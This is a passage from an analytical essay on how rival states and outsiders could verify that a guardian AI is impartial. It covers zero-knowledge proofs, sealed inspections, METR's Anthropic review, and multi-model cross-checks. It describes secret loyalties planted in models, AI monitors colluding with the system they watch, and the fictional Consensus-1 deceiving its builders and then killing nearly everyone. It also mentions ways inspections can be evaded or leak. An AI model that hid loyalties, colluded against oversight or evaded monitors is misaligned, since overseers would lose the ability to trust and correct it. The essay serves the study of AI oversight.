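Zero-knowledge proofs, the mathematical tool that inspired the warhead test, carry over to AI more directly. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A guardian's operators would publish a hash of its weights and then prove statements such as "the weights with this hash gave this answer to this question" without showing the verifier the weights.

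In outline, the software turns every step of the calculation into equations between polynomials. If a step is wrong, two polynomials that should be identical are different. Two different polynomials of degree n agree at no more than n points, so the verifier needs to check only one point, chosen at random after the operators have committed to the polynomials. With polynomials of degree one million and about 10³⁸ points to choose from, a false calculation passes with probability about 10⁻³². The operators mix in random numbers so that the values they reveal contain no information about the weights.

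Such proofs used to take too much computation for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), citing work from 2024, reported that the best methods were thousands of times slower than running the model. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that each response came from a model the provider had committed to. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens per second on one NVIDIA H100 chip. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, so a model of the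 same size that used all of them would need more computation.

Other published speeds are hard to compare with these. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* lists a figure from a company called Attestable of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on an H100, and another of 150 seconds per token for the much smaller Llama-3 8B on a single processor core. It warns that the ratio between the two does not measure progress, since the hardware, models and conditions all differ.

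At FlashProve's speed, outsiders could already demand proof of a serious paired test. If the model writes 2,000 tokens on each of the 6,000 cases in 3,000 pairs, one H100 could prove the answers in about 30 hours. Six million pairs, enough for the longest list of suspected principals, would take 2,500 H100s about a day. A guardian would probably be much larger than Maverick, but its operators would have far more than 2,500 chips.

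The operators could also attach a proof to every order to use force, so that a drone would obey only orders proven to come from the inspected weights. Hardware attestation is meant to do the same, but it relies on signing keys hidden in chips and fails if anyone extracts a key or secretly issues one. The proofs don't depend on such keys. Proving everything the guardian did would multiply its computing costs by 70 or more, but proving a random 1% would not quite double them.

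Proofs about training are much less advanced. Operators could in principle prove that committed data and code produced the committed weights, which would let outsiders confirm the training history without seeing it. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million weights. Maverick has 40,000 times as many weights, and a large training run has many thousands of steps. Until these proofs take far less computation, outsiders will need to replay the training, which requires access to the data and code.

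### Why nobody can simply prove impartiality

A computer can't check the statement "the guardian is impartial", so a proof has to use a calculation instead, such as "across these 3,000 pairs, exchanging the parties changed at most three decisions". The operators can prove that with near certainty, but it is a weaker claim than the one outsiders care about. If the test is mediocre, a pass only roughly halves their doubt about the guardian's impartiality, whether they learn the result from a perfect proof or a trusted witness.

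The operators could prove more than the result of a paired test. Fitting a probe, or steering the activations and counting how many decisions change, is also a calculation on the weights, so they could prove its result without revealing the weights or the signs of attack that the guardian looks for. This seems the most promising use of the technology for a guardian, because it would give inspectors some of the benefits of white-box access without giving them the weights. But the inspectors would have to specify the whole procedure beforehand, and good auditors rarely work that way. In the auditing experiments, investigators succeeded by noticing something odd and following it up.

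Inspectors could choose each calculation after seeing the result of the last, but then the answers could reveal a lot. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among a million, and 29 are enough to locate a gap in the guardian's surveillance to the nearest square kilometre anywhere on Earth. So the parties would have to limit the number and subjects of the questions, which would also limit what inspectors can discover.

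The operators would see the test cases too, since they have to run the model on them. They couldn't adjust a model they had already committed to, but they could train the next version on the same cases, so each inspection would need new ones.

### A sealed site and an erased inspector

When inspectors need to follow leads, the parties could hold the inspection at a neutral site, where the operators would load a copy of the guardian's weights onto machines with no connection to the outside. The inspectors would have full access for as long as they needed and would leave with only a report that every party had read. Guards from several countries would control the doors, and the parties would destroy the machines' storage afterwards.

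This protects the weights quite well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, too many to memorize or hide in a ten-page report. It protects the guardian's methods much less well, because an inspector can easily remember that the guardian watches blood supplies. Governments could supervise the inspectors for years, but few good researchers would accept those terms.

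The parties could use an AI inspector because they can erase it afterwards. They would agree on its weights and instructions, give each side a copy to test, and confirm by hash that the same system was running inside the site. The inspector would examine the guardian in whatever way it chose and then give one of two verdicts, "found a favoured party" or "found none". The parties would then destroy everything it had stored. This arrangement is an information barrier with an AI investigator in place of the simple computer. Even an inspector that one side had corrupted could leak almost nothing, because the verdict carries only one bit and the parties could release it at a fixed hour so that its timing conveyed nothing.

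The drawback is that nobody learns the reasons for the verdict. If it is "found a favoured party", honest operators can't show where the inspector went wrong, and a government that wanted to reject the guardian can use the verdict as an excuse. If it is "found none", outsiders can't tell whether the inspector was thorough or believed a clever explanation from the guardian. Today's AI investigators would not deserve this much trust. The one in *AuditBench* often had the relevant evidence but failed to use it, and only its transcripts revealed this.

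Calibration can partly make up for the missing reasons. The parties could test the AI inspector on copies of the guardian with and without planted loyalties, as they would test human inspectors. The verdicts on those copies reveal no secrets, because the people who planted the loyalties already know the answers. An inspector that scored well would be useful even if nobody knew how it worked, provided the real operators could not hide a loyalty any better than the people who prepared the copies.

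The parties could also keep an encrypted transcript instead of erasing everything, and split the key so that several of them must agree to open it. The transcript would allow an appeal against a disputed verdict. But it is the document the operators most fear, so they would probably accept it only if they could veto opening it. An appeal that the operators could block would be of little use to an outsider who suspected them.

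### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the closest present-day equivalent, human inspectors examined a company's commercial secrets. On 5 November 2026 the evaluator METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. According to a passage of METR's report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw measurements from several stages of training, the computing power devoted to each stage, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

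Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Under the general policy described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company shows evaluators some safety information because it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, and the evaluators publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can.

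Readers therefore got METR's conclusion with only part of the evidence for it. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It was able to publish an analysis of benchmark scores, which put the speed-up at a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable versions of the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. These results support some acceleration, but readers have to rely on METR for how much. The published version leaves out estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measurements, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. Mowshowitz reads the report as implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, and he may be right, but only people who have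 seen it can check.

The terms gave readers more than a verdict. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny also notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Readers therefore know that the check was dropped, though not what it would have found. A guardian's inspectors should have the same right to report what the operators withheld, and the operators should have no right to cancel a check once it has begun.

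Access to private documents also let METR judge whether the public ones gave a fair impression. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risks, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that published only what the company liked would probably have left that out, so the criticism gives readers some reason to trust the parts they can't check.

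The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) went more smoothly. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Across the two reviews, the inspectors who saw more could publish a smaller share of what mattered, as Coe and Vaynman's argument would predict, though two reviews of different subjects are weak evidence.

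The assessment also suggests a limit to verdict-only inspection. A green light is useful for a warhead because the parties have agreed what the readings mean. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another team might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. Evidence about a guardian's loyalty would probably be at least as ambiguous, so the verdict would depend partly on the inspector's judgement. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read everything. A foreign government could not do that to a guardian's operators, so it would have to rely on whoever had seen the evidence.

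## Choosing inspectors and tools that rivals can trust

Every check on a guardian AI relies on people somebody chose and on chips and software somebody made. Inspectors who replay the training need a computer that does the arithmetic correctly. If they test it against a second computer, they have to trust that one too, and somebody has to appoint any committee that vets the inspectors. The researcher Carl Shulman made the same point about interpretability in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. The tools for examining an AI's internals run on computers, so an AI that can hack those computers can change what the tools report.

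Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because rivals must then trust the new checks too. They can avoid this in two ways, both of which arms inspectors have tried. They can make the final check so simple that both sides can examine all of it, or they can arrange the inspection so that each side relies only on what it made itself.

### Equipment that both sides fear

The cabinet used in warhead inspections poses the same problem on a small scale, since the host fears it may be a spying device and the inspector fears it may be rigged. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, note that the host can protect its secrets by using its own instruments in its own building, but the inspector then has little reason to believe the reading. The UK government, in *UK arms control verification programme*, asks for equipment that both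 sides have approved, that can't acquire sensitive information, and that can perform only the agreed tasks.

The usual answer is to build several copies and let chance decide which one to use:

1. The two sides design the equipment together.
2. The host examines every copy for anything that could leak secrets.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and takes others home to dismantle. Any that remain become spares under a joint seal.
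4. Both sides check that the chosen copy works, then use it.

The host finishes its examination before the inspector chooses, so it can't know which copy to rig. The inspector takes home only copies that have never been near a warhead.

Suppose the inspector uses one of ten copies and dismantles five others. If the host rigs one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspector will use it and a 50% chance that the inspector will dismantle it. If the host rigs three, the chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and dismantles only honest ones falls to 5%.

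Britain and Norway practised something similar in 2010. According to a presentation by the UK government (2012), the host supplied and operated the equipment but accepted random selection and confirmatory inspection. Slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, however, call random selection "complex and expensive" and recommend it only when necessary.

It also works only if the copies can differ, so it is much less useful for AI inspectors. Every copy of a model's weights is identical, so if one copy has a hidden loyalty, they all do. The parties could instead have ten teams train ten different AI inspectors and draw lots, but this would cost far more than building ten detectors, and the teams might all use the same contaminated data.

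### A chip that both could trust

Dismantling a machine helps only if the inspector can recognise what is inside. Despite decades of arms-control talks, Washington and Moscow reportedly never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, though each was willing to rely on its own chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, makes the slightly weaker claim that three decades of research on nuclear verification produced nothing mutually trusted beyond extremely minimal chips. Researchers have shown why this is hard by sabotaging chips through changes to their dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The sabotage adds no parts and leaves the layout unchanged, so it would be hard to find even with an electron microscope.

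*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) still proposes to build such a chip. A mechanism added to AI chips would act as a trusted third party, because the major powers would have great difficulty finding an institution they all trusted. Anyone could audit the design, and an enclosure would protect each device against tampering by a determined state. Chinese engineers could read the design, but they would still have to check that the factory had followed it. Scher and Thiergart think that a data centre both sides trust might take years of collaboration, and note that existing open-source processors are far slower than the best AI chips.

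Cankaya thinks researchers should mostly stop trying to make chips that rivals can share. In his design each side relies on its own chips, and the only parts that both must trust are simple optical ones. Suppose a verifier's device computes hashes of everything that leaves a data centre, and the host worries that it will send secrets out along with the hashes. They could proceed like this:

1. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the host an exact copy of whatever the device sends.
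2. The host computes the hashes from its own records and compares them.
3. The host's equipment turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, and sends it on at times of its own choosing. This removes any message hidden in the light or in the timing.
4. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which confirms that the host changed nothing.

Both sides can examine a splitter under a microscope, and it has no logic that could favor either of them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a gateway built on these principles. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They also cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single way of checking a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

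The same arrangement could hold two AI inspectors, one from each side, each running on its owner's computers inside a sealed site. Both would examine the guardian, and the site would release a verdict only if they agreed. A dishonest inspector could still leak one bit by disagreeing on purpose, so Cankaya wants the parties to set how many disagreements they will tolerate before investigating.

This seems a more promising route for rivals than a common chip, mainly because nobody has to prove that a complicated device can be trusted. But Cankaya's draft is explicitly a proposal for others to criticise. It also depends on guards and inspectors who control what enters the building and how it is wired. The host may insist on teams from diverse backgrounds whose members watch one another. Governments would also have to start negotiating the details early. The Institute for Progress has recommended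 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### UNSCOM

The UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, shows what happens when one government captures the inspectors. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. It had no intelligence service of its own, so it borrowed experts, equipment and aerial photographs from governments, especially the United States.

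In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to gather information on Iraq's military and on Saddam Hussein's security. According to the Washington Post, American agents and eavesdropping equipment had been in place for three years without the commission's knowledge. Some of the equipment was reportedly hidden in the system that relayed pictures from the commission's monitoring cameras.

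Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the accusation had now proved at least partly true. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before an American and British bombing campaign, and UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002. The spying doesn't fully explain their absence, because Iraq had other reasons to keep them out, including the bombing and the sanctions. But it made the next inspectorate's work harder from the start. The Security Council set up a successor whose inspectors were UN employees instead of experts on loan. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments should give intelligence to the inspectors but get none in return.

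In Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, a captured inspectorate leaks more secrets for the same detection rate. This also harms an honest inspectorate that comes later, because the host can't tell it from the captured one.

UNSCOM depended on the United States because American equipment was the best available. A guardian's inspectors would probably depend on a few AI companies for the same reason, and some of those companies might be helping to build the guardian. Blix's rule would be hard to apply to borrowed AI models, because a model has to be given the guardian's secrets to analyse them, even if its maker isn't supposed to see them. The sealed site and the splitters could keep those secrets from getting out, but they wouldn't stop a borrowed model from producing a false verdict.

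### Each rival brings its own AI

Each signatory could inspect the guardian with an AI it built itself, so neither Beijing nor Washington would have to trust the other's tool. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman suggests that building one would be fairly easy once AI was a mature technology, since any party could train a model using textbook knowledge. If models from hostile countries then gave the same answer, even people who could not follow the analysis would have a reason to believe it. He compares this to scientists of every religion agreeing about when the dinosaurs lived.

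A verdict is most convincing when it goes against the interests of the government delivering it. If a Chinese AI finds no favouritism in a guardian built in America, that is much better evidence than the same finding from an American AI. An accusation from China would be weaker evidence, because China might want to delay the guardian or extract concessions. The parties could therefore require an AI that alleges favouritism to supply evidence the others can reproduce, such as two matched cases that the guardian decides differently.

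Shulman considers verification much harder when one country or company has a large lead. A government that is behind can't properly assess the leader's AI, and the leader may refuse to hand over the weights because they provide much of its bargaining power. Ordinary software poses a similar difficulty. Russian and Chinese agencies can look for flaws in Windows, Shulman says, but they can't reliably find every one. They could stop using Windows if they found a backdoor, but a search that found nothing would leave them unsure whether one existed.

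### Models from several makers

The parties could have models from several companies check the guardian and one another, instead of each relying on one inspector. Banerjee defends this by arguing that secret loyalties are uncorrelated across companies. A model has a secret loyalty only if a particular principal managed to install it, and one principal is unlikely to have infiltrated every leading company. If one of Claude, Gemini and GPT had a secret loyalty, the other two should detect something wrong with its work. By contrast, he argues, accidental misalignment might affect every company's models at once because the companies all face the same technical difficulty.

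The value of extra inspectors depends heavily on whether they miss the same things. Suppose each of three inspector models catches 60% of partial guardians and wrongly flags 5% of impartial ones, and an outsider initially sees a 30% chance that a guardian is partial. If all three models pass it, that chance falls to about 3% if their errors are independent, but only to about 17% if they all miss the same 40% of partial guardians.

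Banerjee's argument works well for loyalties to an individual executive, who probably controls only one company, but it is weaker for loyalties to a government. Claude, Gemini and GPT are all American, and a Chinese official would want to know whether Washington could have influenced all three. If each had an independent 10% chance of being loyal to Washington, the chance of all three being loyal would be 0.1%. If there were a 5% chance that Washington had secretly compelled all three companies, the risk would be at least fifty times higher. The panel therefore needs models from countries that would not cooperate in such a plot. The developers should also avoid training their models on one another's output, since a loyalty might spread that way.

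Banerjee acknowledges that the method fails if a single actor compromises all the companies, or if one company pulls so far ahead that the others' models can no longer check its work. He thinks it more likely than not that one will pull ahead, so he doesn't think cross-checking is enough. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a closer race, with two American competitors only a month behind the leader. Cross-checking would work better in such a race, though even a month might be a large gap once AI systems were doing most of the research.

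A guardian makes this worse because its mandate requires it to stay ahead and prevent competitors. Even if several companies could check it when it was finished, they might soon be unable to. Cross-checking therefore seems best suited to inspecting the guardian before it starts work. Cross-checking also gives no protection if the models share the same goal. Shulman warned in 2023 that AIs assigned to police one another would fail to do so if they all wanted to take power and could act together.

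### Referees from every side

Shulman argues that the institutions controlling powerful AI should represent all the contending parties. He notes that in the United States, bodies that supervise elections have members from both parties, because a single-party referee for a two-party contest "is not very solid". He wants rival factions to audit the AIs jointly and to approve the AIs' principles by a large supermajority. He also thinks people each faction trusts should help create, train or audit the models.

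The argument holds even if the referees are partisan, as a Republican and a Democrat might be, provided each can notice when the other cheats. This suits a dispute between great powers, which may not believe that neutral experts exist. But representation works only for the parties that have a seat, and it can produce deadlock. The Federal Election Commission, one of Shulman's examples, has six seats, allows at most three members from one party and needs four votes to act. It has often failed to decide contested cases. A panel of American and Chinese inspectors would probably deadlock too, so the parties should decide beforehand whether a tied vote keeps the guardian out of service.

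### Building it together

Rivals could be represented from the start, before there is anything to inspect. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries merge the talent, knowledge and intellectual property of two of their leading companies, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek. The lab would train one base model, and each country would have a version tuned to its own values and political context. The countries would split the computing power for running these models roughly equally.

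The joint lab's proponents want to stop the AI race, not to build a guardian. They reject a simple promise to share models, because either country could secretly develop a better one and share an inferior one. The joint lab is meant to solve this by being the best in the world, so it would work only while it stayed ahead. Its researchers could take what they learned back to secret national projects, which might then overtake it. Control over computing would make this harder. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project would have the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and put them all in data centres that both sides audit.

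Unlike Goldstein and Salib's plan, a joint guardian project would have to produce only one version. If each country tuned its own version, two guardians might disagree about the same invasion, and each government could add a loyalty during its private stage of training.

The main advantage of a joint lab over later inspection is that engineers from both countries would see the data and code as they were created. Shulman says that the more is known about how a product was made, the more places there are where plotters could slip up. But he notes that people have deliberately inserted vulnerabilities into open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and that even a record of every change and every team meeting might not be enough. A joint lab would also bring in more people who could plant a loyalty in the AI, and both governments would be tempted to place intelligence officers among them.

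Joint construction therefore reduces the risk that one country secretly builds the guardian for itself, but not the risk of a small plot inside the lab, so the parties would still need to replay the training and inspect the result. Joint construction also doesn't stop both governments from agreeing to favour themselves over everyone else.

### Consensus-1

The scenario *AI 2027*, also by the AI Futures Project, contains a warning about joint construction. In one of its two endings, the United States and China race to build superintelligent AIs. By 2029 both have enormous automated armies, and after much AI-assisted debate they agree on peace. Their AIs propose to replace themselves with a successor called Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. They design it and its hardware together, and international monitors watch as the United States replaces its chips.

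The deal is a sham because neither AI has the aims its government intended, and Consensus-1 is a compromise between the AIs' own goals. It behaves well until it has won people's trust, then kills nearly everyone in 2030.

This is a fictional scenario, so it isn't evidence that AIs would behave this way. But it shows a gap in the argument for representative referees. Both countries took part, and each had its own expert to check the other's work, yet the experts did not represent the countries that sent them. If each government relies on an AI to tell it whether the joint product is safe, it first has to know its own AI's aims.

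*AI 2027* is more favourable to the underlying idea than the episode suggests. It argues that once people can align a superintelligence to a specification, they can also align one to a treaty. The transition it proposes is meant to work without goodwill. As each country replaces its old AI with the treaty-bound one, it commits more of its infrastructure to the agreement. A government that reneged when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight that 30% as well as its rival. Later, the new AI would be bound to expose any hidden data centres running the old one.

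Neyman's proposal for a guardian AI assumes that alignment has been solved, which would rule out the sham in the scenario but not a version involving secret loyalties. If the American and Chinese builder AIs secretly served small groups within their governments, they could strike a bargain for those groups and vouch for the resulting guardian. To make such collusion harder, each country should use several AIs from separate makers, keep human experts involved in the design while they can still follow it, and let inspectors question the builder AIs separately.

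### Two guardians watching each other

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman suggests that the United States and China could also each build their own guardian if they can't trust a single system. The Chinese one would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one the rest of the world.

This arrangement is attractive because neither side has to believe its rival's guardian is impartial. Washington can assume that the Chinese guardian favours China and rely on its own guardian to restrain China. A guardian's secret loyalty to its own side matters much less when everybody already expects it to favour that side.

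But the two guardians will disagree. If China prepares to invade Taiwan, the American guardian may want to stop the invasion and the Chinese guardian may want to stop the American one from intervening. Neyman raises this case and leaves it unsolved. Two obvious rules both have serious faults:

| Rule | If China invades Taiwan | If the American guardian treats a Chinese exercise as an invasion |
|---|---|---|
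| Act only when both agree | The Chinese guardian blocks any response | The Chinese guardian prevents the mistake |
| Either may act alone | The American guardian intervenes, and the two may fight | The American guardian disables a fleet that threatened nobody |

The parties could add a third guardian to break ties, but then it would decide every important case, and they would again need a single system that both trusted. They could also return disputes to human negotiators, who would usually be too slow. A mutual veto may work best in disputes where neither builder has a strong interest, but the great powers are least likely to fight over those.

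Other countries would have another problem, because the American guardian would be responsible for restraining most of the world, including states that are friendly with Washington but not formally allied with it. If it overlooked an attack by one of these friendly states, the Chinese guardian might have no authority to act.

The balance would also have to last. Each guardian would need to keep improving itself to match the other, and a lead of a few months could let one disable its rival. Because one of the watchman's main duties is to prevent competing superintelligences, each guardian would have to either tolerate the other or attack it. And if the two found that they could both do better by cooperating against their builders, mutual oversight would fail, as it does in the story of Consensus-1.

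Neyman also mentions dividing a guardian by function, so that one system decides on an action, another checks that the mandate allows it, and another carries it out. Rivals could each build one of these parts. The system that checks the mandate could still block a rescue, but its builder would have to defend the refusal from the mandate's text. A self-interested veto would then be easier to expose than if the builder could simply cite general disagreement.

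### When the inspectors are weaker than the guardian

Each of these arrangements may fail when the guardian is more capable than all its inspectors. National inspectors may all miss the same well-hidden loyalty. Models from several companies may agree because none is capable enough to interpret what it inspects, and engineers in a joint lab may approve designs they don't understand. Two guardians that monitor each other avoid this problem only while neither is clearly more capable. In *AI 2027*, the company uses three older AIs to monitor the newest. Two are obsolete, and the third is colluding with the newest, which designed much of the monitoring system.

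Weaker inspectors can still be useful, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. Shulman suggests that a less capable model could cross-examine a more capable one under rules that make lying difficult, such as requiring consistent answers and recorded experiments. He mentions work by Redwood Research in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in code while researchers tested ways to get correct code without letting them through. The researchers made some progress, but their methods were not perfect.

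One of his examples is the scientific practice of registering a hypothesis before an experiment. A guardian could similarly commit in advance to the evidence that would make it intervene. It could give the parties only a hash of these criteria, so that aggressors don't learn what to hide, and reveal the criteria to a sealed inspector after the crisis. The inspector could then check whether the guardian had applied the same criteria to A and B, without having to be the better strategist.

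Checking a guardian against its own rules would catch departures from them. It would be less useful if the guardian had chosen rules that happened to favour its principal, or had failed to collect evidence that would have triggered them. An inspector can more easily check the satellite images the guardian supplies than work out which images the guardian should have taken. The rules would also cover only foreseen situations.

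Questioning several copies of the guardian separately might help, because a truthful copy can report what it remembers, while a lying one has to invent a story that fits everything else. In the interview with Patel, Shulman describes this burden as one reason people find it hard to hide their motives for a lifetime. But identical copies may invent the same story without communicating, and a very capable guardian would make fewer slips.

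Inspectors also have the advantage of time before the guardian enters service. They can study a frozen copy for years as their tools improve, while the copy learns nothing new. If inspection is still too weak, the parties can delay deployment. Inspectors lose this advantage once the guardian begins to improve itself.

The parties could use each approved version to inspect its successor, because the two would be close in ability. But if the approved version has a secret loyalty, it may pass that loyalty on and then certify the successor. Honest inspectors can make mistakes too. If each handover had a 99% chance of preserving impartiality, impartiality would have only about a 61% chance of surviving 50 handovers.

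A better remedy would be to let the signatories keep their own highly capable AIs for inspecting the guardian, sealed off from weapons and the internet. The mandate would need an exception for these AIs, since the guardian is supposed to prevent or audit competing superintelligences. Letting the guardian audit its inspectors would also let it reject the ones most likely to expose it, but without those audits, an inspector might escape and become the competitor the guardian was meant to prevent. The parties would have to choose which risk to accept before the guardian was strong enough to influence the choice.

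## What publics and excluded states can rely on

Most governments would have no say in how a guardian AI is inspected. If the United States built one, China could threaten to obstruct it or to build its own, so it could demand that Chinese engineers examine the weights. Paraguay could make no such threat and would have to rely on a report by somebody else's inspectors, as would an American voter or a minority that fears its own government.

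Some countries outside the top two have more leverage than others. Friedman complains that Plan A treats third parties as peripheral, although Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and bargaining power. For example, a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could ask for a seat among the inspectors in return for continued exports. Countries that don't control such a bottleneck will mostly have to rely on what others publish.

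### When a report deserves belief

It can be reasonable to rely on other people's checks. Hardly anyone can confirm for themselves that Apollo 11 reached the Moon. But the Soviet Union had the space expertise to judge the claim, would have gained a lot from exposing a fake, and could have told the whole world. It never called the landing a fake, which is better evidence that the landing happened than NASA's own statements.

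A guardian's certifiers would likewise need opposing interests, so that a bias in favour of one harms another. Each must be able to publish a dissent without anyone's permission, and the public must be able to notice if one stops reporting.

Inspections reassure outsiders much more when inspectors have the right to publish dissenting findings. Suppose a Paraguayan official thinks there is a 30% chance that the guardian favours the United States. Chinese inspectors would detect this bias 80% of the time, and would wrongly allege it 5% of the time when there was none. If China publishes whatever it finds, and it reports no bias, the official's estimate falls to about 8%. If the operators can block three out of four reports of bias, and none appears, the estimate falls only to about 26%.

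If an inspector says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the inspector found nothing or was gagged by the operators. The inspectors could publish a signed statement every three months saying that they had full access and found no favoured party. If a statement failed to appear, or left out the words "full access", outsiders would know to worry even though nobody had made an accusation. A government could still order its own inspectors to sign a false statement, but it would have little reason to if the guardian was biased against it.

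### Two powers against a third

In August 1939 Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, despite their deep hostility, publicly promised not to attack each other. A secret protocol divided eastern Europe between them, and within a month both had invaded Poland. The Soviet government denied until 1989 that the protocol existed.

Inspectors from two rival great powers protect both their governments, but they protect a third country only from biases that one of them would also want to expose. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible guardians, some are biased. Each power catches 90% of those biased against it, neither reports a bias that benefits both, and there are no false alarms.

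| Kind of guardian | Before inspection | Passed by both powers |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the United States over everyone | 150 | 15 |
| Favours China over everyone | 50 | 5 |
| Favours both over everyone else | 100 | 100 |
| Impartial | 700 | 700 |

The chance that the guardian favours one great power over the other falls from 20% to about 2%, which gives Washington and Beijing good reason to be reassured. The chance that it favours both of them over Paraguay rises slightly, from 10% to about 12%, because the inspection rules out some of the other possibilities but not this one. Some of this favouritism might be visible in the mandate, for example as an exception for its drafters. The rest could be a secret loyalty that both governments' inspectors knew about and agreed to ignore.

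Adding a certifier helps a country only against biases that would also harm the certifier. Paraguay could expect Brazil to object to a guardian that favoured the United States and China, but not to one that favoured Brazil in a dispute over the hydroelectric dam that Brazil and Paraguay share. Paraguay would want another certifier for such disputes.

People whose own government threatens them are worse off still. Neyman's watchman is supposed to prevent genocide, and any government that might use force against its own people has a reason to prefer a guardian that is slow to notice. A certificate signed by every member of the United Nations would do little to reassure the Rohingya of Myanmar. They would need a certifier that answers to them, such as an exile organisation with the right to name an expert, and governments would probably resist giving it that right.

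### Decision records

Operators can offer outsiders a lot without giving them access to the model. The simplest step is to publish the guardian's decisions and reasons, including decisions to do nothing. To avoid teaching aggressors what to hide, operators could publish a hash of the record at first and the full record two years later.

A useful record would include the guardian's estimate of how likely an attack was, because outsiders can check such estimates against events. Suppose the guardian held back in 100 cases where the suspected aggressor was an ally of the operators and 100 where it was not, and put the chance of invasion at 20% each time. About 20 cases in each group should have ended in invasion. If 40 of the cases involving allies did, and 20 of the others, the guardian has been understating the danger from those allies. Outsiders can make this comparison without access to the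 guardian's weights. They have to leave out cases where the guardian intervened, because nobody can know what the army would have done otherwise.

A small country would rarely have enough cases of its own to judge whether the guardian's warnings are well calibrated. Even with a well-calibrated guardian, if a country received ten warnings that each gave a 20% chance of invasion, four or more would come true about one time in eight. Excluded states would therefore have to pool their records.

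Operators could make the record uninformative by giving the same reason, "the evidence was unclear", for many different decisions. They could also redact or omit awkward cases. Entries would be more informative if they had fixed fields for when the guardian learned of the threat, its estimate, the threshold, and the clause of the mandate it applied. To expose omissions, the guardian could send a numbered receipt for every call for help. A government whose call had no entry could produce its receipt, and everyone could see any gap in the numbers.

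### The right to submit test cases

Outsiders could also write their own paired cases to see how the guardian treats the disputes they fear. Great powers will test what happens when the United States and China swap places. Vietnam would want cases that swap it with China, and an exile group would want cases that swap a government with the people it rules.

An aggressor could use its test cases to look for gaps in the guardian's surveillance. To prevent this, each party could submit its pairs in batches of several hundred and receive only the number of pairs in which the decision changed. The operators could attach a proof that the inspected weights produced the answers.

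The operators would presumably insist on a right to refuse cases that might expose secrets. If they could refuse even 5% of 3,000 pairs, they could drop 150, which may be enough to remove every case that touches their vital interests. Each refusal should therefore count as a changed decision unless independent auditors who have seen the case agree that the secret is real. Even with this rule, the guardian might recognise the cases as tests.

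### Auditors whom the operators did not choose

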